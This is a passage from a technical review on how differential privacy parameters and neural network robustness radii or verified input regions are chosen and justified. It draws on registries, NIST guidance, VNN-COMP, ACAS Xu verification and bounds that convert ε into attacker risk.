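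Seven of the 12 experts thought people often overlook the privacy unit. The experts also disagreed about δ, which gets less attention because everyone agrees it should be small. An expert's rule of thumb for δ can be dangerous if nobody works out what it allows. One expert suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For the hospital's 50,000 patients that is about 0.0045, which would allow a procedure that publishes the full records of about 224 patients on average. Another expert suggested 1/(n log n), which would limit the same procedure to less than one patient on average.

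In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) observed how practitioners use other people's choices. They built a searchable database of 21 deployments and gave it to 16 people who had made or evaluated a real deployment. The participants thought aloud as they picked out a good and a poor deployment, planned a new one and looked for emerging norms.

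They considered the most common ε together with the privacy unit and the usefulness of the data, rather than simply copying it, and some asked whether a project needed differential privacy at all. When planning the new deployment, they looked for similar ones but disagreed about whether to judge similarity by the size of the dataset or by its subject. For the hospital, one person might choose a medical dataset as the precedent and another a dataset of 50,000 people, and the two precedents could use different values of ε.

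The participants also preferred deployments that disclosed more. This gives organisations a reason to be open, but they can describe a weak guarantee in detail. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) report that the participants saw a risk that popular but poor choices would become standard.

### NIST's guidelines and the proposed registry

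NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, are the closest thing the United States has to an official standard. When presenting the draft, Near and Darais put setting and interpreting ε first in a list of four hazards, ahead of buggy algorithms, systemic bias and poor security. The final version, which they wrote for practitioners of all backgrounds, presents a pyramid of factors that a buyer should consider.

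The guidelines' questions about the privacy unit, the software and the raw data help the officer evaluate a claim such as "ε = 8", but they do not set a limit on ε. Khavkin and Toch, whose survey appeared after the final guidelines, still write that there are no "silver bullet" guidelines for choosing ε.

NIST has also proposed to host a public registry of deployments, an idea Dwork and colleagues put forward in 2019. Ted's list has served as an informal version since 2021. In 2024 the privacy company Oblivious started a fuller one, which it developed with OpenDP, an open-source software project at Harvard. This registry went online in September 2025, alongside NIST's draft proposal, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025).

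The public could comment on the draft until December 2025. The group was still revising it in response in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources* (2026). A month earlier, Howarth (2026) wrote in *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* that NIST aimed to release a public plan around June and launch its own registry around August 2026.

The draft has three levels of disclosure. An entry at the first level needs only basic information, such as who published the data and what it is for. The second adds ε, δ and the privacy unit. Only the third includes the reasons for the choice and how the organisation accounted for any privacy lost while tuning its program. An organisation could therefore register "ε = 8 per patient" without explaining the 8, although everyone would see that the entry was at the second level.

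An editorial board would check whether entries are complete, but Howarth says it would not judge the quality of a deployment. This is probably wise, because organisations might not submit entries to a board that could criticise them. Some of the 16 practitioners already worried that an entry could attract regulators or extra scrutiny. Because the board would not assess quality, a place in the registry would not be an endorsement, but a company could easily present it as one.

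### Precedent as a reason

A precedent shows the officer that an organisation made a useful product at a certain ε and was willing to say so publicly. That helps to answer colleagues who think differential privacy never works in practice. It is much weaker evidence that people were safe. If an insurer learned someone's diagnosis from the published data, the patient and the publisher might never find out, so a lack of known harm doesn't count for much.

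The details of a precedent often don't match the new case either. Suppose the hospital's company cites Apple's use of ε = 8 to learn on which websites people mute videos. Apple's guarantee covers one visit to one website and limits what even Apple can learn about it, and muting a video is rarely sensitive. The company could also cite the Opportunity Atlas, a Census Bureau dataset on economic mobility with a reported ε of 8. According to Ted, its documentation suggests a type of noise that requires a δ above zero, but does not report a δ. Ted warns readers not to use the list for broad comparisons between organisations.

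Precedent becomes circular when organisations rely on each other's choices. Israel's Ministry of Health released artificial records of births in 2024 and aimed for a total ε below 10, citing past releases as its benchmark. Khavkin and Toch identify that benchmark as Ted's list. The ministry's final value was 9.98, and its release is now on the list too. The next health agency that consults the list will find one more value just under 10, but no new evidence that 10 is safe. The ministry published a thorough technical paper, so readers can at least trace where the number came from.

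Altman and colleagues see the same thing happening more widely, and write that the few values people have gathered in blogs and spreadsheets are becoming "de facto benchmarks" for engineers. They propose collecting more values with more context. A larger registry would help if its entries included independent reasons for the values chosen. If most entries were justified by common practice, as seven of the 42 deployments in Khavkin and Toch's survey were, the officer might mistake one early guess for a consensus.

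Values of ε might also drift upwards. An organisation under pressure to make its data accurate has a reason to choose the highest ε that others have accepted, and the next organisation can then choose a slightly higher value. Khavkin and Toch report rising values in both commercial and governmental deployments over the last five years, but they have few data points, and more complex uses of the data could also explain the rise.

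Precedent is more useful for challenging a large ε than for defending one. Altman and colleagues hope the registry will let the public ask why a system lacks protections that similar systems have. If another hospital has published an equally accurate model of readmissions at ε = 2 per patient, the company can no longer say the task required ε = 8.

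## How robustness radii and verified input regions are chosen

Researchers who certify image classifiers mostly use the same few radii, which became common between 2017 and 2019, whereas organisations that publish differentially private data disagree about ε. In aviation, engineers can choose an input region to cover the speeds and distances at which aircraft might meet.

### Where the standard radii come from

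Many robustness papers use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, usually with a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This means an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 brightness levels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this radius popular by training networks to resist such attacks. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.3, which is 30% of the range from black to white. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) gives both figures as the limits of its robustness claim.

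Mądry and colleagues wanted the attacker's permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity", so that the altered image would still look like the original. They used the ℓ∞ norm because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice, and left better measures of similarity to future research. Mangal and colleagues also say the radii are small because the changes are meant to be invisible. That aim explains why a radius should be small, but it would justify 4/255 about as well as 8/255.

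The usual ℓ2 radii come from work on randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues reported results at several round-number radii. Their classifiers correctly labelled and certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. They explained the scale by listing the pixel changes that a radius of 1 allows. The list shows how large the changes are, but not whether an attacker would stay within that radius.

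Later researchers who wanted to show an improvement had good reason to keep these numbers. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) compares its ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues at steps of 0.5. A team that preferred a radius of 0.7 would have had no published figure to compare with. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and takes several of its defences from a public leaderboard. Mangal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024, and without shared radii it would be very hard to tell which of the proposed defences work best.

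A shared radius is less useful to a buyer, because it permits different attacks on different datasets. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 2.3 levels. Over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, each changes by only a third of a level. Cohen and colleagues address this by arguing that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so smoothing can certify larger radii on them. A developer can therefore aim for a larger radius on large images, but a buyer still can't treat 0.5 as the same protection on both datasets.

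The method also limits the radius. With noise of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified no ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's probability is at least about 0.99993, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.95. The largest radius a company can claim therefore depends partly on how much noise and computing time it used.

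### Whether an attacker needs to be invisible

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) challenged the reason for small radii in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences shared the same "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most a fixed distance. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

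Attackers can usually make an obvious change, even when they would prefer a subtle one. The papers' most common example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

They also argue that distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Two images can be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original even though one looks nearly perfect and the other badly damaged. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any of these norms. A radius large enough to include such changes would also include images that look obviously different.

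By 2018, many radii no longer fitted their original purpose of keeping changes invisible. Gilmer and colleagues note that then-recent papers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, usually allowed changes large enough to see. The belief that a radius measures visibility has persisted. Cullen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of certificates, call the size of the certified region a "reliable proxy" for how detectable an attack is, and cite Gilmer and colleagues, who had argued nearly the opposite.

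Most of these objections don't apply to Mangal and colleagues' defence of the radius as a minimum requirement, since it doesn't assume that attackers will stay within the radius. Their defence also suggests a way to choose the radius. If a classifier should ignore any change that people cannot see, researchers could test human viewers to find the largest distance at which every change goes unnoticed. The result would probably differ between datasets, and a radius of 0.3 on MNIST would be far too large.

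A radius can also come from an attacker's circumstances. Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism an earlier study of spam filters that limited how many features of a message the spammer could change. They think the study gave a realistic justification for that limit.

### What the verification contest checks

VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that verify neural networks, shows how researchers choose input regions when they are free to propose any. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, up from 25 benchmarks in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 3,618 tasks consists of a network, an input region, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

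The proposers of the benchmarks set their regions in very different ways:

| Benchmark | Input region | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | Radius of 1/255 around CIFAR-10 images, leaving out those that are easy to attack or to certify | Same label |
| Traffic signs | Radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 around three random images per network | Same label |
| Indoor objects | Camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre | Same label |
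| Power grid | Changes in demand, adjusted so that a simple attack finds no violation | Predicted solution nearly satisfies the grid's limits |
| Two-level lattice networks | The same square for every network | Output above or below a random number |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Every state within fixed bounds | Safety constraints hold and continue to hold |

Several of these benchmarks use regions chosen for their difficulty. One new benchmark uses radii of 8/255 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and selects images by how long a leading tool took to settle them. This is sensible for a contest, since tasks that every tool can solve don't help rank the tools. But a high score therefore gives little evidence about whether the regions matter to anyone who uses the networks.

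Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks but do not sort them by where the properties come from. On a generous reading, seven of the 23 check something a system has to do in use. Two of these concern the stability or safety of controllers. The other five concern collision advice for aircraft, the remaining life of aircraft parts, limits on a power grid, predictions inside databases and video services, and filters for chatbots. Even among these seven, some input regions are unrelated to the requirement. The proposers of the power-grid benchmark used real limits for the outputs, but they say their changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

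The contest's specification language has also limited which properties benchmarks can specify. The older version could not express trigonometric functions, for example, so the power-grid team had to build the check of the grid's limits into the network. A version released in 2026 can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks, and every benchmark in the main track now has a specification written in that version.

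Proving the properties is becoming much easier. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which two people built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, settled 3,108. A developer who can state a useful property for a small network now has a good chance of getting an answer.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

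The best-known requirement-based benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Since that might be too large for certified aircraft computers, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

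In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks give sensible advice. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The selected network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft). It has 300 hidden units in six layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

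One of their ten properties covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score anywhere in this region. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours of computing.

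The region has physical units, so anyone can check what it means. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3° per second moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet, so for aircraft at the same altitude the advice comes far too late to prevent one. The property is still worth proving, since a network that recommended no turn here would be clearly broken. But a reader who saw only the description "directly ahead and moving towards the ownship" might think the proof showed much more.

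The full results were mixed:

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the "clear of conflict" score below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Never rank "clear of conflict" worst in that situation | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| Do not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, ahead and approaching | 42 | Held |
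| Do not advise it when the intruder is close, ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Held |
| Advise a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Held |
| Advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Held |
| Never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, advise only that turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

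The other two properties, which also concerned consistent advice in a particular region, held on one network each.

The 35 failures came from a problem with the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The failure in the last row was a real fault in the network, whose advice differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

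#### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even if all ten properties had held, the aircraft might still collide. Each property concerns one run of one network, but the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the situation that the next advice must address. A series of individually reasonable turns can lead an aircraft into another's path. Engineers can rule this out only by analysing the networks together with the motion of the aircraft (a closed-loop analysis). Katz and colleagues recognised this need and suggested combining their method with earlier work on when collisions are impossible.

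Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such an analysis for the whole operating range. The range, taken from the networks' training data, includes distances up to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, and every angle. They also made assumptions that favoured the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice instantly and exactly. A system that fails under these conditions is very unlikely to be safe in worse ones.

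The method starts from collisions and works backwards. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks have only a finite number of possible inputs. With a coarse grid, the possible collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier situation remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the latter case, the program has found an encounter that begins outside the system's range and ends in a collision.

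The program found collisions within a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, a fast intruder came into range and the system ordered a turn at once, but the aircraft it was guiding was too slow to avoid the collision. Bak and Tran suggest that a range of more than 60,760 feet might fix this. In another case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path.

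Simulations could easily have missed most of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found about 17 collisions per batch between aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found on average about one collision in every 14 batches.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a smaller region. Under their assumptions, the version of the system with rounded inputs prevents collisions whenever its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and does not cover the original networks, which receive exact inputs. They found a collision using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range. An operator could require the aircraft to stay within the proven range, but few unmanned aircraft could fly that fast, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour.

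Other researchers have since looked for proofs with no time limit. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) studies networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. It builds on an earlier proof about the aircraft's motion that established which advice is safe in each situation, so the remaining step is to prove that the network always gives safe advice. This answers the objection to single-output properties, because the property now comes from an analysis of the whole encounter.

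None of this work shows that the ACAS Xu system itself is unsafe. Bak and Tran analysed networks that compress an early prototype. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which examines how to certify networks of this kind, describes the later open-source versions as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

### Regions that follow from an operational domain

An operational domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant and permitted to work. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, starts from this domain in its machine learning guidance, a concept paper updated in 2024. Under EASA's "learning assurance", a developer describes the operational domain, works out what inputs the model will receive in it, and shows that the training data and the model's behaviour cover those inputs. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a joint standard for the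 development process, ARP6983/ED-324.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods together and published their report in 2023. Their example network estimates how long an aircraft part will last. Collins also proposed a benchmark of this kind to VNN-COMP, and Ladner and colleagues describe its three types of property. The robustness properties let between 2 and 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40% around a randomly chosen point. The monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20%. The "if-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the readings are in certain ranges, so they are the closest to an operating requirement. Collins is an aerospace company, but it still had to choose some percentages that do not obviously follow from how the part wears out.

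A verified region can be derived from facts about the domain, as with the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot can travel at up to 3 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared, takes 0.2 seconds to react and has a sensor that can be wrong by 0.1 metres. At speed v, it needs v²/8 metres to stop, plus 0.2v for the reaction time and 0.1 for the sensor error. The network should therefore brake whenever an obstacle is within v²/8 + 0.2v + 0.1 metres, which is about 1.8 metres at full speed.

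This region differs a lot from the engineers' original box, which left out obstacles closer than 1 metre and speeds below 2 metres per second. It also shows why the robot need not brake at half a metre per second when an obstacle is 1 metre away, which was the earlier worry. At that speed it needs only about 0.23 metres to stop, and the network brakes when the obstacle is 0.6 metres away. But checking the new region reveals a fault outside the original box: at 0.2 metres per second or slower, the network's score never exceeds the threshold, so the robot never brakes. The engineers can then decide whether such a slow collision could hurt anyone.

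### Mistakes that other people can find

A region of this kind may still be wrong. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and its stopping distance at full speed would rise from about 1.8 to nearly 3 metres. A warehouse manager could discover this by wetting the floor and measuring the stopping distance. Researchers could find the mistakes in the ACAS Xu work in a similar way. They could see that one requirement was too strict, and Bak and Tran could show that the system's range was too short for a slow aircraft.

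A radius of 8/255 is much harder to prove wrong. If a company uses it because other papers do, no measurement of the company's cameras or attackers can contradict the choice. The company would first have to claim that the radius corresponds to something, such as the largest change that viewers fail to notice or the error of a particular camera. When Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness around five arbitrary points, its advice changed within a distance of 0.05 at two of them but not within 0.1 at the other three. They concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set individually.

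Requirements are easiest to turn into regions when a network has a few inputs with physical meanings, such as the five in ACAS Xu. For an image network with 150,528 colour values as input, nobody can write down the ranges that correspond to "a stop sign in the rain". Some VNN-COMP benchmarks avoid this problem by putting an image-generating network in front of the one under test. In one benchmark, the network under test steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The region limits the aircraft's position and heading, which an engineer can check against a real taxiway, and the generator produces the corresponding images.

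But the generator also has two inputs that represent changes in the surroundings, each allowed to vary from −0.8 to 0.8. These inputs have no physical units, so justifying the range would require comparing the generated images with photographs from the taxiway and showing that the range covers the weather and light in which the aircraft will operate.

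## Whether a parameter can be turned into a probability of harm

Even a company with a good reason for choosing ε = 8 may be unable to tell the hospital's officer how likely an insurer is to learn a patient's diagnosis. For differential privacy, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives part of the answer by converting ε into a limit on how much an attacker's beliefs can change. No comparable rule exists for a certified radius, and turning a verified input region into a probability requires data on how people use the system.

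### From epsilon to an attacker's beliefs

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a dataset except one, and wants to know whether a certain person's record is there too. If the attacker thinks this has probability p, the prior odds are p/(1 − p), so a 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. After the attacker sees an output y, Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[y if the record is there] / Pr[y if it is not].

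When δ = 0, differential privacy limits that last ratio to e^ε. The posterior odds are therefore at most e^ε times the prior odds, and the posterior probability is at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

At ε = 1, a 10% suspicion can grow to odds of at most 2.72 to 9, or about 23%. The limit depends heavily on what the attacker believed beforehand:

| ε | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
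|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 10% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 23% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove that this conversion also works in reverse, so a procedure that keeps within the limit for every dataset, person and prior satisfies differential privacy with that ε. They also show that an attacker can gain the most percentage points when the prior is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At the hospital's ε of 8, that prior is 1.8%, and the attacker's probability could rise to 98.2%.

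These limits concern whether someone's record is in the data, but a patient is more likely to worry about the diagnosis in it. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) shows that the limit for a diagnosis is weaker if the company's definition compares datasets with and without a record. To compare a record that lists HIV with one that doesn't, the proof has to remove the first record and then add the second, and each step can multiply the odds by e^ε. The odds can therefore grow by a factor of e^(2ε), about 8.9 million at ε = 8. If the company's definition compares datasets in which one record is replaced with another, the factor is only e^ε.

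The formula also leaves out anything the attacker could learn without the patient's record, such as the link between smoking and cancer in the earlier example. So ε limits only the extra risk from a patient's own record, and the total chance that an insurer guesses the diagnosis can be much higher.

#### What delta changes

With δ above zero, the limit on the attacker's beliefs can sometimes fail. People often describe (ε, δ)-differential privacy as the pure version holding with probability 1 − δ, but Kazan and colleagues point out that this is wrong. They prove a usable substitute. For any failure probability δ′ larger than δ, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ′ if we replace ε with

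ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ)).

Suppose the hospital's δ is one in a million. If the officer accepts a 1% chance of failure, ε′ is almost exactly 8, but the limit could fail for as many as 500 of the 50,000 patients on average. If the officer accepts only a 1 in 50,000 chance, ε′ rises to 8.05. A small δ therefore barely changes the figures in the table, but in the rare cases where the limit fails, nothing bounds what the attacker learns.

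The conversion also makes repeated releases easier to judge. Kazan and colleagues consider a subscription service that publishes statistics every day with a privacy loss that looks small (ρ = 0.01). An attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone subscribes could become at most 83% sure after a week and 96% sure after a month, with a 1% chance that the limit fails.

### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

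An organisation can also start with the risk it would accept and calculate ε from that. Pathiraja and Reiter ask it to name the largest factor B by which a release may multiply an attacker's odds. A release can multiply the odds by at most e^(2ε), so the organisation can stay within B by setting ε to at most ½ ln B. If it accepts a doubling of the odds, ε can be at most about 0.35. If it accepts a tenfold increase, ε can be at most about 1.15.

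The tolerable factor may depend on what the attacker already believes about people who take part. Pathiraja and Reiter measure this by dividing the odds that someone has a disease if they are in the study by the odds if they are not. They use the example of a genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of whom had it, compared with about 1 in 800 people in the population. An attacker who knows these figures gives a participant a 50% chance of having the disease and anyone else 0.125%, so the odds ratio is about 800. In the example, a fivefold increase is tolerable for this attacker, which gives ε = 0.80. An attacker who doesn't know how rare the disease is has a ratio of 1, and only a doubling is tolerable. The agency uses the smallest ε that results, 0.35.

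The biggest jump in this example, from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2, happens as soon as someone learns that a person took part. No choice of ε can prevent it, because ε limits only what the published statistics add.

The hospital can best use the calculation to challenge the company's choice of ε. By this method, a company that chose ε = 8 has accepted that a patient's odds may grow by a factor of 8.9 million. An officer who finds that intolerable can reject 8 or ask for evidence that the real risk is far smaller. Pathiraja and Reiter offer their factors of 2, 5 and 10 only as illustrations, so someone still has to justify B. But B is easier to discuss than ε, because a patient can have an opinion about whether their odds may double.

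Their method assumes δ = 0, but Kazan and colleagues describe a similar one that allows a nonzero δ. In their example, a government agency publishes monthly statistics about who uses a secure database. It wants 99% confidence that a year of releases will not raise anyone's suspicion about a particular person by more than 20 percentage points. This requires a total ε of 0.81, and with a good composition theorem the agency can use an ε of 0.135 each month.

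#### Setting the noise from the attack

Differential privacy also limits how far an attacker can reduce both false alarms and misses, as Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) explain in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*. A false alarm is naming someone who isn't in the data, and a miss is failing to name someone who is. If δ = 0, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 2.7% of the people in the data at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 4.

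Developers usually choose ε, calculate how much noise it requires and then convert ε into an attacker's error rates. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this adds more noise than necessary. A training program satisfies many guarantees at once, with a larger ε for each smaller δ, and converting from one pair ignores the rest. The paper's method computes the attacker's best possible error rates directly and searches for the least noise that meets a target. When GPT-2, an early language model, was trained to tell positive from negative text, this method raised accuracy by as much as 18.3 percentage points with the same limit on the attack. A team that uses it will report a larger ε than a team that uses the usual method, even if both promise the same protection against that attack.

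Kulynych and colleagues warn against limiting only the attacker's overall accuracy. With accuracy capped at 75%, an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate could have a detection rate about 30 percentage points higher than under the usual method. They recommend limiting the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, because an attacker who is rarely wrong is the most dangerous. They leave open which rates would satisfy data protection law.

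*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) proposes an indicator that shows a data owner which people in the dataset stand out most at each ε. In a study with 56 participants, those who saw the indicator chose more consistent values of ε. Consistent values can still be too high, and the indicator compares people with each other but does not give a probability of disclosure.

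### Reconstructing a record

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) argue in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that detecting membership, meaning whether someone's data was used in training, is often the wrong thing to worry about. For example, people usually join a social network openly, and would mind much more if a stranger recovered their private messages. Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, while reconstructing a photograph or message requires the model to leak much more information about it, so protecting against reconstruction can take less noise.

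The odds formula explains most of the difference. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) applies it using the chance of guessing the secret without any information as the prior. For a random nine-digit number, that chance is one in a billion, and at ε = 8 it can rise only to about one in 335,000. An attacker trying to detect membership often starts near 50% and can reach 99.97% at the same ε.

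Real secrets are rarely so random. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that would stop an attack from closing more than 5% of the gap between a blind guess and certainty. It is 17.8 for random nine-digit numbers and 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails, where the surrounding text offers clues. For nine-digit passwords it is only 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. The last two values are low enough to protect the secret that is easiest to guess, and people with unusual passwords are much safer.

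A diagnosis is easier to guess than a random number. An insurer who knows a patient's age and prescriptions may have narrowed the possibilities to two, and ε = 8 would then allow the insurer to become nearly certain which is correct. Even if the company truthfully reported that nobody can reconstruct a patient's full record from the model, the officer would still not know whether the diagnosis is safe.

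Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derive a single limit for all three risks in the title. They apply it to the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6. Under their limit, an attack can raise the chance of success by at most 52 percentage points, compared with more than 99 under a standard conversion. They report a rise of less than 0.001 points for an attacker trying to infer who has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

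That last figure is an average over mostly healthy people, so it doesn't give people with the disease what they need, which is a limit on how often an attacker identifies them. Guessing "healthy" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, so an attack that exposed every sick person would raise overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that a company could make a risk look small by assuming an attacker who knows less than a real one would. For a patient's HIV status, they distinguish a marketer, who knows only how common HIV is, from a journalist, who looks up a particular person. The hospital's insurer is more like the journalist.

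### Worst cases and measured attacks

The limits so far assume the strongest possible attacker and the most exposed person. Cyffers uses the earlier emoji survey to argue that a large ε can be less alarming than it sounds. A 75% chance of a true answer took an ε of about 9.3 there, compared with ln 3 (about 1.1) in the two-coin survey. The odds formula explains the difference, because an attacker with no prior knowledge starts at odds of 1 to 3,789 when there are 3,790 emoji, instead of at even odds. Models have far more possible outputs than that, which may be one reason large values of ε protect people better than expected.

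The comparison depends on the attacker having no idea which emoji someone will pick. If the attacker already gives one emoji a 10% chance and the survey reports it at ε = 9.3, that estimate rises to 99.9%. A large ε may do little to protect a secret the attacker already suspects, even if it protects an unpredictable one very well.

Measured attacks are usually far less successful than the theory permits. Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images, giving the attacker all the other images and access to every step of training. The attack began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. Different training settings with the same ε and δ led to different success rates, so ε alone did not determine the risk. An attack that produces a convincing record may still leave the attacker unsure whether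 that record was in the training data, because differential privacy limits that certainty, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows.

Some researchers conclude that the worst case is a poor guide to choosing ε. *Attaxonomy* (2024), which classifies attacks on differential privacy, argues that the attacker assumed in the definition is often far too strong for this purpose. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) observes that worst-case reasoning is natural when an event would have immense consequences, but that people often do better to plan for the most likely outcome. Planning for the most likely outcome seems sensible when a hospital is choosing how to publish average waiting times, but less so when the data are HIV diagnoses.

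A failed attack sets no upper limit on risk. Ted describes the proof as giving an upper bound on the risk and an attack as giving a lower bound. Hayes and colleagues found that an older attack, which saw only the finished model, failed at every reasonable privacy setting, while their own did better by orders of magnitude at large values of ε. Anyone who had relied on the older attack would have underestimated what a better-informed attacker could do. Swanberg and colleagues also found that their attack on a version of GPT-2 with ε = 10 recovered far fewer secrets than the best possible attack on an idealised version of the same noise.

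The hospital would publish only the finished model, so attacks that require seeing the training steps don't apply directly. But it can't recall the model once people have copied it, and a patient's HIV status will still be sensitive in twenty years. Attacks are worth running because a successful one shows that the model leaks private information and can expose a bug. According to Ted, the Census Bureau used the results of an attack when choosing its privacy parameters, as did LinkedIn for its statistics on individual posts.

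Part of the gap between proof and attack comes from loose accounting. Kazan and colleagues consider a series of queries with ε = 0.05 each and an attacker who starts with 50% confidence. Adding up the ε values allows the attacker to pass 80% after 28 queries, but the best composition theorem shows that this takes 96. As Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) stress in *That which we call private*, a better analysis can lower ε greatly without changing how much privacy anyone loses.

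Researchers can also prove a limit for a weaker, more realistic attacker. Unlike a failed attack, such a proof covers every method that this attacker could use. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) proves such a limit and recommends reporting it only alongside the worst-case limit. That would suit the hospital's officer, because a second proof's assumptions about insurers would at least be explicit.

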